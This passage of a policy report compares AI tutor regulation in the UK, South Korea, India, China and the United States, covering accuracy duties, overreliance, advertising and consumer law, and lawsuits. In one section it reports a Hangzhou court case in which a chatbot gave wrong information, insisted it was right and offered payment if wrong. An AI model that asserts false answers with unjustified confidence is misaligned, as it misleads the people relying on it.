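The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The closest rules on tutoring are the product safety standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, which apply in England. They are guidance, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department updated them on January 19, 2026, adding a section on cognitive development.

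That section includes most of the designs that researchers have tested against homework outsourcing. By default, a product should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student for input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives solutions more freely should require some friction or a teacher's approval. The product should also report to teachers how often students use it in place of their own thinking. Signs of this include pasting text into an answer box and clicking to reveal a solution.

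These rules are sensible, although tutors that give hints first have had mixed results in trials. The standards allow exceptions, such as for reviewing prior knowledge, which could cover a candidate who wants full solutions after a mock exam.

The department is less specific about accuracy. It sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require suppliers to publish their products' error rates. It expects products to perform consistently as intended, and suppliers to back their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". The rule most relevant to confidently wrong explanations is in the section on manipulation, where the department says products should not flatter users or portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence". A tutor that was 90% confident in its answers to hard questions but right on only 60% of them would seem to break this rule. A calibration test could show this, but the department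 doesn't require one.

Under another rule, products should avoid statements such as "I think", so that pupils don't treat software as a person. This could make it slightly awkward for a tutor to express doubt. Instead of "I'm not sure about this step", it would have to say something like "This system often makes mistakes on this kind of step", which may be better because it gives the student a reason for the doubt.

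Some of the standards suit younger pupils better than exam candidates. Under the standards, products should have time limits that students can't override, and should treat a spike in night-time use as a possible sign of distress. Many candidates study late in the weeks before an exam, so a school could get a lot of false alarms.

The standards don't apply to the app in the example. A family can buy a tutor that gives full solutions immediately and never flags uncertainty, and the department has no power over it. The Online Safety Act covers some AI services, but it deals with illegal content and content harmful to children, such as encouragement of self-harm, not with incorrect physics.

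Consumer law applies to private purchases across the UK. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that mislead consumers, and the Advertising Standards Authority expects advertisers to hold evidence for factual claims. The quality rules generally don't cover free content, so a student who gets a wrong explanation from a free chatbot has less protection than one who pays.

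The rules for schools may soon become stricter. In November 2026 the Department for Education opened a consultation on certifying education technology, including AI tutors (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). The department would run the scheme itself and check whether products meet safety requirements (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). Participation could become a legal requirement if too few companies join. A week later Paul Waugh, a minister, went further and said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools, in response to a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots" (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026).

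The government is also paying for its own AI tutors. It expected to choose up to eight bids and make the tools available to schools from 2027, according to the announcement *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. The tools must meet the department's standards. A government team is also working with hundreds of teachers on national benchmarks, with examples of classroom interactions and clear scoring criteria. If the benchmarks score whether explanations are true, they could fill the biggest gap in the standards.

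### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU's law, it applies its main duties only to a list of sensitive uses, which it calls high-impact AI. The education entry covers only the evaluation of students in early childhood, primary and secondary education. A system that grades high-school students would be high-impact, but a tutor that explains Suneung questions at home would not. That entry also leaves out university grading, whereas the EU's law covers every level of education.

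Suppliers of high-impact systems must manage risks, provide for human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The supplier of an ordinary tutor mainly has to tell users in advance that the tutor uses generative AI and label what the AI produces, so, as in the EU, it can comply fully even if the tutor teaches incorrect chemistry.

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act and has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small for a large company, and it would apply to a missing notice rather than a wrong explanation.

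Other Korean laws leave a similar gap. The Fair Trade Commission can act against false advertising and require a company to substantiate its claims. The Product Liability Act covers harm to life, health or property caused by manufactured goods, so it is doubtful that it applies to an app, and it doesn't cover the loss of a university place.

### The official AI textbooks

In March 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Education introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing, starting with some primary grades and the first years of middle and high school. The software adapted exercises to each pupil and showed teachers how their pupils were doing. Commercial publishers developed the textbooks, and official reviewers checked them before schools could use them.

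The legal status of South Korea's AI textbooks was in dispute before schools began using them. In December 2024 the National Assembly voted to reclassify them from textbooks to "educational materials". The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, and the ministry let each school decide whether to use them in the first year. The Assembly passed a similar bill in August 2025, after a change of government, and it became law.

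The news site Rest of World reported in October 2025 that students and teachers had complained about factual errors, technical problems and extra work. The number of schools using the textbooks had fallen from 4,095 in the first semester to 2,095 in the second. Some of this fall must also come from the change in status, which made the textbooks harder for schools to fund. There seems to be no published error rate, so it is unclear whether the textbooks were less accurate than printed ones or than the chatbots pupils already used.

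The Assembly's change of status made it easier for schools to avoid software that many teachers disliked. As a side effect, it removed the only stage at which the state checked the content of AI teaching products in advance. A Korean textbook has to pass an official review, but a school can adopt educational materials without one. The review evidently didn't catch everything, and reviewers would also have struggled to check a chatbot, because they can't read every answer a language model might give.

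### Arguments for and against stricter duties

The main argument for stricter duties is that suppliers' claims get little independent checking. The EDDS Institute told the UK Parliament in written evidence that certification and procurement schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents and policy statements. It found little independent verification of how products behave. The same criticism applies to the EU, where the supplier of a high-risk tutor will assess itself. It also seems to apply to the English standards, because a company can meet many of them on paper. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the January update but doubted that many of the tools in schools already met it.

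Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that the professional body for human tutors fears the government's AI tutors will lack human oversight. Tutors have a financial interest here, but the concern is reasonable because the human tutors in the LearnLM trial caught mistakes.

Supporters of a slower approach argue that companies can't follow rules that nobody has defined. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed its high-risk duties partly so that technical standards and guidelines would be ready first. This is a fair point, particularly about accuracy, because a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy means little until someone decides which questions to test and who marks the answers. It justifies delaying the duties, but not exempting tutors from them entirely.

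The Commission leaves tutors out because they generally don't make final decisions about a student's education. That is true, and wrong explanations probably do little harm to most students. But a supplier's mistake can reach every student who asks the same question, and families can't easily compare products when companies don't publish error rates.

A very accurate tutor could fail a legal limit on errors because of a few mistakes in the regulator's answer key. Suppliers might also make their tutors decline too many questions, which would send students to general chatbots that the limit might not cover. Requiring suppliers to publish error rates for each subject, measured by an outside body on questions the suppliers haven't seen, would avoid most of these problems. This wouldn't restore the 17-year-old's place, but it would have let her parents check the tutor's error rate in chemistry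 before they paid for it.

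## Rules in India, China and the United States

The tutor's false statement about expanding gases would probably break no rule in India, China or the United States either. China's rules come closest to covering it, because they require AI suppliers to work on making their output accurate. India and the United States mostly act when a company makes false claims about its product. None of the three countries would give the 17-year-old a realistic way to get compensation for a lost place.

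### India's coaching rules assume a building

India's main guidance on coaching is the Ministry of Education's *Guidelines for Regulation of Coaching Center* (2024). The ministry sent them to the states in January 2024 as a model to turn into law, and they are not legally binding on their own. Some states, including Bihar, Goa and Uttar Pradesh, already had coaching laws.

The guidelines define coaching as tuition or guidance for more than 50 students, which could include an app with thousands of subscribers. But most of the provisions only make sense for a physical centre. A centre registers with the local authority, teaches only at its registered address, and should have at least one square metre of space per student. Its tutors are people with at least a degree. The ministry doesn't mention online courses or AI in the guidelines, so a state that wanted to cover an app used at home would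 probably have to write that into its own law.

One clause could affect AI tutors in coaching centres. It requires the tutors who taught a class to resolve students' "doubts", the usual Indian word for questions about the material. A centre that sent all these questions to a chatbot would seem to break this rule, even if every answer was right. The ministry probably wasn't thinking of AI, because the clause is in a section on mental health and its stated purpose is for students to feel satisfied.

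Where a state has adopted the guidelines, a student or parent can complain to the local authority, which has 30 days to deal with it. The fine is ₹25,000 for a first offence and ₹100,000 for a second, and after that the centre can lose its registration. The guidelines don't provide for compensation. The refund rule may be more useful to a dissatisfied family, because a student who has paid in full and leaves midway gets back the fees for the remaining period within ten days.

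The Bureau of Indian Standards has also written a standard for coaching centres, which covers lesson design, learning assessment and feedback. Indian standards are generally voluntary unless the government makes them compulsory, so an AI tutoring company does not have to follow this one.

### Indian advertising and consumer law

India's advertising rules are more likely to cover an AI tutor. The Central Consumer Protection Authority's *Guidelines for Prevention of Misleading Advertisement in Coaching Sector, 2024* (2024) apply to every form of advertising by anyone engaged in coaching. They cover anyone who "provides coaching", with or without a centre. Their definition of coaching includes "academic support" and sets no minimum number of students.

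Under these guidelines, a company may not falsely claim that its service is of a particular standard or quality, or suggest that enrolling will ensure a good rank. Any disclaimer must be in the same font as the claim it qualifies. An advertisement that promised "accurate NEET solutions" in large letters and added "AI can make mistakes" in tiny ones would therefore be risky. A company that makes no claim about accuracy faces much less risk, since the guidelines don't require it to measure or publish an error rate. Vague slogans such as "truly teaches" are also hard to challenge, because a regulator can't test them the way it could test a claim of 99% accuracy.

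The authority enforces the law against coaching companies. Zee Business' *CCPA slaps Rs 54.6 lakh fine on 48 coaching centres* reports fines totalling ₹5.46 million, though the article attributes them to 18 institutes rather than the 48 in its headline. If 18 is right, the average fine was about ₹300,000, roughly the price of 200 monthly JEET AI subscriptions. The Consumer Protection Act 2019 allows much larger fines, up to ₹1 million for a first misleading advertisement and ₹5 million for later ones.

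Taxmann's *Consumer Protection Act*, an analysis by a legal publisher, describes later notices to JEE and NEET coaching institutes over guaranteed selection, promised ranks, missing refunds and "deficiency in service". Deficiency is the most relevant ground for a complaint about a wrong explanation because it concerns the quality of the service. No Indian case seems to have applied it to an AI tutor's answers.

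The student's family could also bring a claim themselves. In 2020 India's national consumer commission held that coaching centres, unlike schools and universities, fall under consumer law. A district commission can order a refund and award compensation for losses caused by negligence, and it charges no fee for small claims. This may make it easier to bring a case in India than in China or the United States.

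The family would still find it hard to win, because they would have to show that the company was negligent and that its mistake caused their daughter to lose the place. One wrong answer from a tutor that is right 97% of the time is weak evidence of negligence. Their case would be stronger if the company had received several complaints about the same explanation and not corrected it. The Act doesn't cover free services, so a student who got the explanation from a free chatbot could not make this claim.

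### Data protection and AI policy in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child, including most first-time JEE and NEET candidates. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent to process a child's data, and it may not track children's behaviour or target advertising at them. The fine for breaking these rules can reach ₹2 billion. The duties will apply from May 2027, 18 months after the government published the detailed rules in November 2025.

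The law's accuracy requirement covers only personal data, so a tutor could breach it by recording a student's date of birth incorrectly but not by misstating the first law of thermodynamics.

The ban on tracking could make errors harder to find, because it might stop a company from comparing the explanations students read with their later mock-exam answers. The rules let educational institutions monitor pupils for educational purposes, but it is unclear whether a private app counts as one. If it doesn't, the company might have to limit the comparison to adult students.

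The national AI Governance Guidelines, also from November 2025, are voluntary. The government decided to rely mainly on existing laws rather than pass a general AI act. It has since introduced binding labelling rules for realistic synthetic audio and video, aimed at deepfakes, but there seems to be no 2026 rule for AI tutors.

The education ministry's most recent steps concern research and teaching. In September 2026, education minister Pralhad Joshi asked the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which writes India's national school textbooks, to study how AI affects learning and creativity, according to Business Standard's *Joshi urges NCERT to study responsible AI use, protect student creativity* (2026). In October, NCERT released an introductory AI course for Classes 9 to 12. One of its five units explains why AI makes mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *NCERT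 releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12* (2026). The unit could help students understand that a fluent answer may be false, but it won't tell them which parts of an answer to doubt.

### China's accuracy duty

China has the most rules that bear on AI tutors, and they pursue several different aims.

| Chinese measure | Main target | Who has to act | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy clause, 2023 | Errors | Suppliers of public AI services | Yes |
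| Clause on minors, 2023 | Overreliance | Suppliers of public AI services | Yes |
| Limits on photographed questions, 2021 | Overreliance | Online tutoring companies and homework apps | Yes |
| School guide to generative AI, 2025 | Mainly overreliance | Schools and education departments | No |
| AI literacy framework, 2026 | Errors and overreliance | Schools and pupils | Guidance |
| Suspension of features during the gaokao | Cheating | AI companies | Unclear |

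Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) requires suppliers to take effective steps, suited to the type of service, to make their output more accurate and reliable. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The internet regulator issued them together with the education ministry and five other bodies.

China's final measures require suppliers to take "effective" steps to improve accuracy, whereas the April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could have guaranteed. A supplier can therefore comply even if its tutor sometimes gets chemistry wrong. A supplier that did nothing to check or improve its tutor's answers could be in breach, but the measures set no maximum error rate and don't define "effective".

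The phrase "suited to the type of service" might justify a higher standard for a gaokao tutor than for a chatbot that writes jokes. But the more detailed national standard may not help much. Its 2024 predecessor treated inaccurate content mainly as a risk for sensitive uses such as medical information, and did not include tutoring among its examples. Translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubt that the stricter parts of the standard are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

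Students can complain to the supplier, which must publish its complaints procedure and response times, or to the authorities. Officials can demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms. If no other law sets a penalty, they can warn the supplier, order it to fix the problem, and suspend the service if the supplier refuses or the case is serious. So a complaint could get the explanation about gases corrected for other students, but the measures don't provide compensation for the student who complained.

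### A Chinese lawsuit over a wrong answer

A Hangzhou Internet Court case that Chinese media reported in January 2026 shows how a claim for compensation might go. A chatbot gave a user researching university applications wrong information about a university's campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The user sued for ¥9,999 and lost.

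The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. The court found that the company had done enough by warning users that the chatbot's answers could be wrong and by using common methods to improve accuracy. It also held that the chatbot's offer of money didn't bind the company, and that the user hadn't shown actual loss.

A gaokao candidate would face the same obstacles. Even if she could prove a loss, a general warning might protect the supplier. This standard is generous to suppliers, since students in the Canadian database course still lost marks after seeing such warnings.

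A customer in China has a stronger case if the company lied to sell the product. Consumer law gives a defrauded customer three times the price paid, with a minimum of ¥500, and advertising law bans guarantees of exam success. Before the 2026 gaokao, the education ministry warned families about advertisements claiming that AI could predict the questions, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

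Wang Yuxin, a candidate in that report, said that AI sometimes gave wrong steps for less common physics questions, and that she then turned to textbooks, standard answers and teachers' explanations. The ministry's warning was about false advertising and wouldn't have helped her with this problem.

### Chinese limits on overreliance

In July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the Chinese government told online tutoring companies not to offer photo search, in which a pupil photographs a question and gets the solution. The rule was part of a campaign to reduce homework and private tutoring, and the government argued that photo search made pupils lazy thinkers. That December, the education ministry ordered homework apps with this feature to go offline until they had changed it and a provincial authority had approved them.

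The rule applied regardless of how accurate the solutions were. The campaign focused on grades 1 to 9, but local authorities were supposed to apply similar rules to companies that tutor older pupils.

General chatbots now do much the same thing, apparently because the rule covers only tutoring companies and homework apps. In *中小学生该不该有“AI学习搭子”* (Beijing Daily, 2026), a tenth-grader said they looked up at least three mathematics problems a night and would get stuck on half of them without AI. The article also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly a fifth of pupils used AI to do their homework. In the county study, years after the ban, exam scores fell among AI users, who mostly used general chatbots.

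The 2023 measures do cover those chatbots. Article 10 requires suppliers to take effective steps against minors' overreliance on generative AI or addiction to it. This could support a rule that a tutor must ask a 17-year-old to attempt a problem before showing the solution, but the measures don't state such a rule, and a supplier might argue that a time limit is enough. A time limit would do little to stop students from outsourcing problems to the tutor, because that takes only a minute.

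Schools have more detailed guidance. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), written by a ministry committee, says that primary pupils should not use open-ended generation on their own. Middle-school pupils may analyse the logic of AI output to a moderate extent, and high-school pupils may use AI for exploratory learning. The guide also says that education departments should keep a whitelist of tools for schools.

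Some local authorities have added their own advice. *北京市教委发文“小学生不建议独自使用AI工具”* (Qilu Evening News, 2026) reports that Beijing's 2026 guide also advises against primary pupils using AI tools alone. Gaokao candidates are in the age group with the fewest restrictions, and a whitelist for schools doesn't control what they install on their own phones.

In its newest document, China's education ministry asks pupils to judge AI output for themselves. *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (唐 and 刘, 2026) describes a framework with 12 indicators, one of which covers checking whether information is accurate and suits the task. Local authorities must include AI literacy in their evaluations of schools and pupils. A ministry official warned them not to turn it into another exam target, an easy mistake in a system built around the gaokao.

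China's government may eventually test education models before schools use them. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other government bodies in April, calls for a security review of large education models. The review's stated aim is content that is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good", which a tutor could meet while still teaching incorrect physics. But the plan also calls for model evaluation standards and for assessments of what applications can do, and either could include a test of whether explanations are correct.

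### Switching off AI during the gaokao

Chinese AI companies disable some features while candidates sit the gaokao. On the morning of June 7, 2026, reporters stood outside an exam centre in Shenzhen and sent Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, a screenshot of a mock gaokao paper. Doubao replied that the feature was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each session. *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？记者在考点实测！* (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026) reports that Yuanbao, Qianwen and DeepSeek also refused the screenshot once the exam had started.

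*Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that companies did something similar a year earlier. It is unclear whether the government orders these suspensions. Asiae's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police held a joint meeting on exam security in spring 2026. But *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) reports that shortly before the exam, Baidu said it had received no notice about restricting its chatbot, and an iFlytek employee had no definite information. The companies may be acting on informal requests, or on their own judgement of what the government wants.

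Xie Yongjiang, a law professor whom Shan quotes, argues that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in exam security. If a candidate smuggled in a phone, a working photo solver could add a hundred marks or more to their score. But phones are already banned and exam centres have signal jammers, so the suspension is a backup in case both fail.

The restriction also affects people who are not taking the exam. The Shenzhen reporters used a mock paper, so the chatbots were evidently refusing practice questions as well as real ones. An eleventh-grader revising at home that morning would have lost the feature too. The inconvenience is small, because it is limited to a few sessions a year and Doubao's customer service said its other functions would work normally.

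The suspension comes too late to affect either of the main harms, but it shows that companies can switch off a specific feature for millions of users at set hours. If a regulator asked, they could presumably use the same controls on school nights to require students to attempt a problem before seeing the solution.

### American law on accuracy claims

The United States has no federal law on the accuracy of AI tutors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

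The closest enforcement case involves Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general text, and that the tool's model suited only academic writing. The settlement barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers, but Workado didn't have to pay anything. A company that breaks such an order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

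The same reasoning would apply to a tutor that is good at only one subject. GPT-5 Nano reached 94% accuracy in JEE Main 2025 mathematics but did far worse in chemistry. A company that built a tutor on this model and advertised "94% accuracy" without naming the subject would invite a similar complaint.

The FTC has also acted against exaggerated claims about learning. In 2016 the maker of the brain-training programme Lumosity paid $2 million over claims that included better performance at school. The FTC seems not to have brought a case about whether an AI tutor's explanations were true, and it may not want to. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. This suggests that it is reluctant to punish a supplier for what a tool might produce if the supplier itself hasn't deceived anyone.

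### Lawsuits by American students

An American student can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. State consumer laws often allow private lawsuits, but she would generally have to show that the company made a false or misleading claim. A successful suit could recover her parents' subscription fees, but compensation for a lost university place would be much harder to win.

American courts have mostly refused to hear claims of bad teaching, which lawyers call educational malpractice. In a 1976 California case, a student who graduated from high school reading at about a fifth-grade level sued his school district. The court rejected the claim partly because experts disagree about what good teaching is and many things besides teaching affect whether a student learns.

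An AI tutor's error can be easier to prove, because experts agree on whether a gas always cools when it expands, and a saved chat shows exactly what the tutor told the student. It is still hard to show that the error caused her wrong answer, since she may also have misread the exam question or heard the same mistake from a friend. A court could reasonably accept that the tutor was wrong and still dismiss the case.

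Parents have a better argument if a tutoring company broke a specific promise. In 1992 a US federal appeals court let a former college basketball player pursue part of a contract claim against Creighton University, which he said had promised him tutoring and other support that it didn't provide. By analogy, parents could sue a company that promised to have a teacher check every chemistry answer and never did. They would probably fail if the company had promised only an AI tutor and delivered a mediocre one.

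Product liability is unlikely to help. In 1991 another federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. The European court reached much the same result in the horseradish case. A judge might treat an app's design differently, but American product liability, like the EU's, generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

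### American schools and chatbot laws

US federal education policy encourages schools to use AI. In July 2025 the Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring and teaching materials if they met each grant's conditions. It also set out principles for responsible use, including leadership by educators. The guidance covers tools that schools buy. Federal law prevents the department from controlling the curriculum, but states have more power. Ohio, for example, required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, though a district's policy doesn't apply to apps that students use at home.

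State laws on chatbots and minors mostly concern emotional harm. California's companion chatbot law took effect on January 1, 2026. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law probably doesn't cover a tutor that only discusses school subjects, but it may cover a general chatbot that also acts as a friend. Giving a student a wrong academic explanation would not violate the law in either case.

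Under Utah's AI law, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement. If a tutor falsely told a Utah parent that teachers had checked its answers, the company couldn't blame the model. The rule applies only to statements that would already be illegal, and a tutor's false statement about gases usually wouldn't be.

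The US federal law on children's online privacy protects only those under 13, so it wouldn't apply to a 17-year-old. India's corresponding rules will cover anyone under 18.

### Regulating models, claims, schools or pupils

| | The model or service | The seller's claims | The school or coaching centre | The pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No binding accuracy duty | Coaching advertising rules, consumer law | Model guidelines, binding only if a state adopts them | Lessons on why AI makes mistakes |
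| China | Duties to improve accuracy and limit minors' overreliance | Advertising and consumer law | Whitelists and advice by age | AI literacy framework |
| United States | State laws, mainly on emotional harm | FTC and state consumer law | Federal funding guidance, state and district policies | No national rule |

Advertising rules are practical because they let a regulator hold a company to the accuracy it claims, without deciding how accurate a tutor should be. But the regulator has no claim to check if the company doesn't publish a figure. If India and the United States punish companies for publishing false error rates but don't require them to disclose error rates at all, cautious companies may prefer not to publish any.

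Regulating the model itself avoids this problem because the rules apply whatever the company advertises. They also cover general chatbots, which coaching rules tend not to cover. The weakness in China is that nobody outside the government can tell what level of accuracy regulators expect, or whether they have ever tested an AI tutor's answers to physics questions.

Another objection to letting a government judge accuracy is political. The Chinese article that requires suppliers to improve accuracy also requires them to uphold socialist core values. A regulator enforcing both could insist on the official answers in history while paying little attention to errors in chemistry. Limiting the accuracy duty to subjects with published syllabuses and answer keys would reduce this risk but leave history and essay questions uncovered.

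Rules for schools and pupils are easier to introduce because they don't require confronting AI companies, but they are the least likely to help a candidate who studies alone at home. Lessons on checking AI output depend on the candidate noticing that something is wrong, and in the statistics chatbot experiment, the chatbot's errors most harmed learners who knew less about the subject.
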